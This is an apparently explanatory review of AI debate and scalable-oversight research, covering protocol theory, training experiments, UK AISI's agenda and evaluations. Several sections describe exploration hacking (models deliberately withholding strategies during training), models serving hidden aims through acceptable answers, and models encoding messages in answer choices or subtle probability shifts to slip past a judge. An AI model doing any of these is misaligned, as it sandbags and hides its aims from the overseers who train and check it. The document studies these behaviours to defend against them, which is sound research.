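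Pfau wanted to measure how often stable arguments exist, and suggested a dataset of "proof advice" problems. In each, the judge must decide whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different, valid proof, so checking correctness doesn't settle the answer. For instance, you can prove that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum by using compactness or by repeatedly halving the interval. To persuade the judge, the debaters have to argue about which proof is clearer or more natural, which Pfau took as a stand-in for the taste involved in research advice. Researchers would know the right answers, so they could count how often honest debaters find a stable argument for them. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this domain.

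Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving said that the theory assumes the two share the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If she is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails. In the code-review case, an Alice who planted a bug knows which line it is on, but a copy of her without her notes may not.

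### Evidence that fails together

The first preprint proposed a general way to achieve stability, which is to collect many independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement and take a majority vote. It warned that the protocol can't check independence, and that safety depends on independence for anyone who uses voting. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose each piece is wrong 10% of the time. A vote over 101 pieces is almost never wrong if their errors are independent, but if all 101 rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time, and Alice can't reduce that by adding more pieces from the same source. A judge who checks the pieces one by one sees the same error rate in both cases. Even if the correlation between errors is only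 0.01, any number of pieces is worth no more than 100 independent ones.

The post's author does not work on debate, had no specialist check the analysis, and stresses that the protocol's designers had already named the problem. The post goes too far in presenting the case where every piece fails at once as the worst possible. With the same 10% error rate per piece, the vote is wrong nearly 20% of the time if a shared fault ruins just over half of the pieces, with a different set affected each time. As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and not relying on the vote if the correlation is too high, although a patient prover could build up a clean record first.

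The analysis is aimed at the 2025 version. The corrected definition already allows errors to coincide, and under it even a very large majority vote stays stable, with a factor of about 2. But stability only limits the damage when Bob misjudges the evidence, and evidence can mislead even when he judges it correctly. If fifty studies reuse one faulty dataset, the majority may be wrong even though Bob is right about what every study found. Someone still has to decide whether the rule for combining the evidence is sound, and a mistake there lets a false conclusion through.

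### A limit on protocols of this kind

Barnes had also written that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how fast a debate reveals which side is dishonest. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their example, an AI defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, and she is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, one false paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. In their protocol, Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

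This protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. Honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and the result holds for every question, not just on average. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how much the conclusion depends on each. Across $d$ levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. If the tree is three levels deep, every split has 99 subclaims and $\rho$ is 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, while the full tree has 970,299 end points.

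Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not look inside. Any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. Better black-box protocols will therefore not solve the problem of the unstable honest arguments that Barnes had in mind. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past this limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which is close to Barnes's second hope, or by relaxing the black-box assumption.

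Removing one of the debaters doesn't avoid the limit either. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally able models, proper incentives and at least one truthful debater. In the theory of debate, truthfulness is supposed to follow from the incentives, but equal ability is a real assumption, as Irving's reply shows. The paper instead proposes a single prover that commits to a full list of the questions it would ask a human, along with the answers, and proves cryptographically that they lead to its conclusion. The verifier then checks a random sample. If the conclusion would still hold with 1% of the answers wrong, a false conclusion needs more than 1% wrong answers, and 200 checks will miss them all only about 13% of the time.

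This works only for conclusions that still hold despite a few errors, and Li and colleagues show that for a single split, this robustness is a special case of stability. The paper also covers answers that follow a simple polynomial, where one check is enough. The verifier must also have a complete description of the computation, even if it is too large to carry out. The paper leaves open what to do when nobody knows how to perform the task, as is often the case in research.

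### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned from the judge models' labels for the subclaims at every iteration, and the prover learned from its rewards at every fifth iteration.

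Neither the prover nor the estimator improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear progress either, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

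Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, and deny that small scale is the whole explanation. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations. The one-billion prover received at most 20 updates, and a model that can't write a relevant subclaim is unable to respond to subtle incentives. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents found strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed during training. Training the estimator on labels also departs from the protocol, in which its reward is the opposite of the prover's.

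They do not regard the result as a refutation. They did not test obfuscation, since their debates were shallow and had no deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment bears more on whether training can reach an equilibrium, which the safety case must also establish. They recommend first making the judge's labels reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and testing hidden flaws only once both players can learn.

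## The remaining gaps and the AISI research agenda

Even if a theorem about prover-estimator debate is correct, training may not reach the equilibrium, human judges may not be reliable enough, and a model may give correct answers while using them to pursue its own aim. In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team published an agenda for working on gaps like these.

The team starts by writing a safety case sketch for a promising alignment method and looking for claims that nobody can yet support. It then restates each gap as a problem for specialists in an existing field, such as complexity theory, and funds people who have the right expertise but don't yet work on alignment. The team wants to coordinate research this way because which work is most useful depends on what everyone else is doing. Researchers can't easily see those dependencies, so they drift towards problems that are elegant or easy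 to experiment on. In his April 2025 talk, Pfau said the plan was to fund as many attempts at each subproblem as possible.

One subproblem, "eliciting bad contexts", is to take a model that behaves well on some set of questions and find nearby inputs on which it would misbehave. Debate researchers assume that someone will solve this problem, which interpretability researchers can attempt without decoding a whole network.

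The team began with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. Developers could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, and use it for alignment research without fearing sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than most goals, though the team has not finished defining it. Debate rewards correct answers, which is a stricter target than honesty. The team hopes a formal definition of honesty would let it relax the stability condition.

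Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher who commented on the agenda, did not expect debate to work out, but he was glad that the team had arrived at subproblems that would be useful more broadly. The team agreed that some of its ideas should not depend on debate. Exploration hacking, for example, could affect any method that uses reinforcement learning, though a better theorem about prover-estimator games would mainly help work on debate.

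### What the Alignment Project funded

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025. Many of the alignment questions in its call for proposals concerned scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI said this was largely because of what its own teams and collaborators had been working on. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

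UK AISI described three of the 60 winning projects, none of them about debate. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford, are developing a training method whose end point is easier to predict, which is relevant to whether training reaches the intended equilibrium.

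The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) mentions a second round of grants. The website of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. Irving has announced a $160 million grant to Resolution from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which is several times the size of the government-led fund.

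### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens only the strategies that a model tries. Suppose a debater wins half its debates and would win 90% if it exposed a certain kind of lie, but it attempts this only once in a billion debates. In a million training debates, the chance that it makes at least one attempt is 0.1%. Developers would see its win rate level off at 50%, but the debater would be far from an equilibrium, so a theorem about equilibria would not apply to it.

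This can happen by accident, or models can do it deliberately, which is called exploration hacking. Two debaters with the same hidden aim could both hold back. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) successfully fine-tuned language models to resist reinforcement learning on chosen tasks. This shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

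Better protocols may help with the accidental kind. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under their protocol, where honesty is always the best strategy. But this doesn't help if the model refuses to try that strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a November 2026 paper, argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

UK AISI's team proposes several kinds of evidence that a model has not held back. One kind would be theoretical. Existing theorems guarantee that training converges when the quantity it minimises has a single valley, but neural networks don't meet that condition. Pfau suggested using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers such models, to study whether a model's apparent convergence survives small, well-chosen changes to its weights. He said researchers were still far from such results. Another kind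 of evidence would come from inside the model, through the search for bad contexts.

The team also wants to measure how much reward further exploration would bring. Developers could, for instance, freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But a model that avoided a strategy in the first round of training can avoid it again in the second, so the test is more convincing if the opponent is a model that developers have separate reasons to trust. The team would also deliberately train models to exploration hack, to see which countermeasures work.

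### Systematic human error

Random mistakes by human judges average out over many judgements, but systematic mistakes persist, and a debater rewarded for winning will learn to exploit them. Steiner asked which errors would not count as systematic, given a detailed enough model of human judgement. He thought the concept could become as broad as the whole alignment problem, which would make it too hard to define before applying it. He wanted research on how to build up such concepts safely, or take them from other learning processes.

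Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to avoid describing the errors at all. He assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without saying which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may choose a classifier $R$ that marks questions as unreliable, as long as

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the questions $x$ come. Bob can then rewrite the judges' answers to the marked questions however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive every error pattern of that size. In the team's reply to Steiner, the protocol reports uncertainty when such errors could flip the answer.

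Suppose a claim rests on 1,000 human judgements, $\mu$ covers only those questions, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Bob can then change ten answers. The claim survives if it needs only a majority and 900 judgements support it, but if it needs all 1,000, a single change defeats it. So the proposal again favours arguments that can lose some support and still hold.

The choice of $\mu$ is a problem. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but debaters can steer towards strange questions on which people are usually wrong. Developers could base $\mu$ on the questions they observe trained debaters asking, but they would then have to assume that judges are reliable on those questions. If $\mu$ instead covers ordinary questions, all 1,000 judgements in the example may fall within the 1% that Bob can rewrite, in which case Alice loses even if she is right. The computer engineer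 Wei Dai raised a similar worry in the comments, using questions about whether computer programs ever halt. Bob could reject every answer relevant to one program, because those answers are a tiny share of the total.

Wei Dai also asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving suggested paying for better judgements where possible, with larger teams, more expertise and more time. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the limit by what is useful rather than what is safe.

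In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, including Pfau, were more pessimistic about human judges. They point out that debate and similar methods assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly. In alignment research, a subtask might be to decide how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately altered model provides about whether the next model will scheme, and experts will disagree. Splitting up a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this is true an open question. If experts are wrong about a large share of such subtasks, $\varepsilon$ will be too large for many arguments to survive.

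### Acceptable answers with a hidden aim

When a task has many correct answers, a model can choose among them to serve its own goals. In his talk, Pfau described a model that a research team consults many times. Each reply is reasonable, but the model never mentions one promising line of research, or gradually makes the team's code easier to attack later. A judge who rates the replies one at a time has no reason to mark any of them down. The choices can also carry messages, since picking one of 1,024 equally good answers can encode 10 bits, and a hundred such answers can encode 1,000 bits.

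*Unexploitable search*, a May 2025 post in UK AISI's debate series, explores how to make a model choose at random among good answers, since a random choice cannot favour a hidden aim. Some training methods already reward randomness, but fully optimising for it is probably intractable. Without full optimisation, a model can vary harmless details, such as variable names, while leaving the same weakness in every program.

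The post instead proposes a game in which Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil", and then Alice answers. Bob wins if his test flags her answer and he can produce another answer that passes and scores about as well. Because Alice doesn't know the test, her best strategy is to spread her answers over all the good-scoring options. If every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart with a similar score, at least half of her answers will be harmless at equilibrium.

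A critic in the comments saw no way to get from half to nearly all. Bob could also pick a test that flags harmless answers, pushing a well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones. The post's side replied that most high-scoring answers are probably harmless, so random choice would rarely do damage. In low-stakes settings, it would be enough to stop Alice from serving the same hidden aim across many answers. The post's side conceded that high-stakes settings need a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code.

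The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from how a human would continue the same work. According to the reply, this would limit the model to roughly human ability and require fresh human work throughout training. The reply also outlined a test of the game, in which researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it on the game and count how often the holes appear. The method would have proved useful if the rate returned to normal after a number of training steps proportional to the number of bad examples. This would show that the game can remove a known bad habit, which is easier than stopping a model that is actively looking for a way round the game.

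A debater can pursue a hidden aim within the debate itself, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows for a form of doubly-efficient debate. One debater, Alice, reports a probability at each step, and the other, Bob, can challenge any that is too far off. Suppose they are debating whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to hint that poor maintenance is to blame. She shifts every probability in a direction that depends on this hidden fact, but by too little for Bob to challenge. Her chance of winning hardly changes, but someone who reads enough of the transcript can work out the fact.

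The leak is slow. In the least sensitive case the theorem covers, each shift must stay below 1 in 2,400, and Alice needs millions of steps to reveal much. As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average deviation over many rounds. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch shifts of 1 in 2,400, though this makes more work for the judge. But the remedy stops only steady bias, because Alice's shifts would average out to zero if she alternated between high and low in a prearranged pattern.

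### Standards for testing debate

UK AISI's agenda lists three ways to test an oversight method on today's models. The first is sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system and researchers compare the result with an expert's. This works only on tasks that some people can already check, and such tasks may be unusually easy to oversee. The second is to test an assumption in the safety case, for example by changing some judgements slightly and seeing whether the conclusion changes. This requires no superhuman task. In the third, a red team trains a model to have a hidden aim, using any data and training methods within a compute limit. Other researchers then apply the oversight method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

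Barnes and Irving both think such experiments should aim for very high reliability with trained judges rather than a small gain over a baseline. This fits the safety case, which needs a low error rate, so an improvement that still leaves many errors does little to support it.

Most debate experiments before 2025 measured gains over a baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews them. When judges had to answer questions about a passage they could not see, debate often beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. The advantage shrank when judges could see the passage, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting it. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weak models as judges, and found smaller gains. Some studies also made consultancy look worse than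 it was by forcing the consultant to defend answers it would not have chosen.

Human knowledge may have inflated other early results. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed tests of simple oversight methods and concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Elasky and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid some of these problems. A strong model answers a problem and defends its answer, a critic chooses whether to agree, and a weaker model, the judge, sees everything and decides whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check. They scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising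 right and wrong answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

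The last column covers only correct verdicts. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the critic's claims instead. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the coding problems, so extra computation alone does not explain it.

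The experiment addresses one part of the safety case: whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal for rewarding correct answers. It did not train any debaters, so it offers no evidence about exploration hacking. It also hardly tests recursive debate, since the critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain and later rebuttals added nothing. The results don't meet Barnes and Irving's standard. Where debate worked, judges scored within 3 points of their critics, and across the five pairings the critics judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly.

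These tasks also had checkable answers, whereas debate is meant for work that people struggle to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to make the tests more like that work while still knowing the right answer. Researchers could use questions that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and measure how much an oversight method helps the non-experts. Or they could use research projects completed after the model's training cutoff, so that the researchers know the outcome but the model does not.
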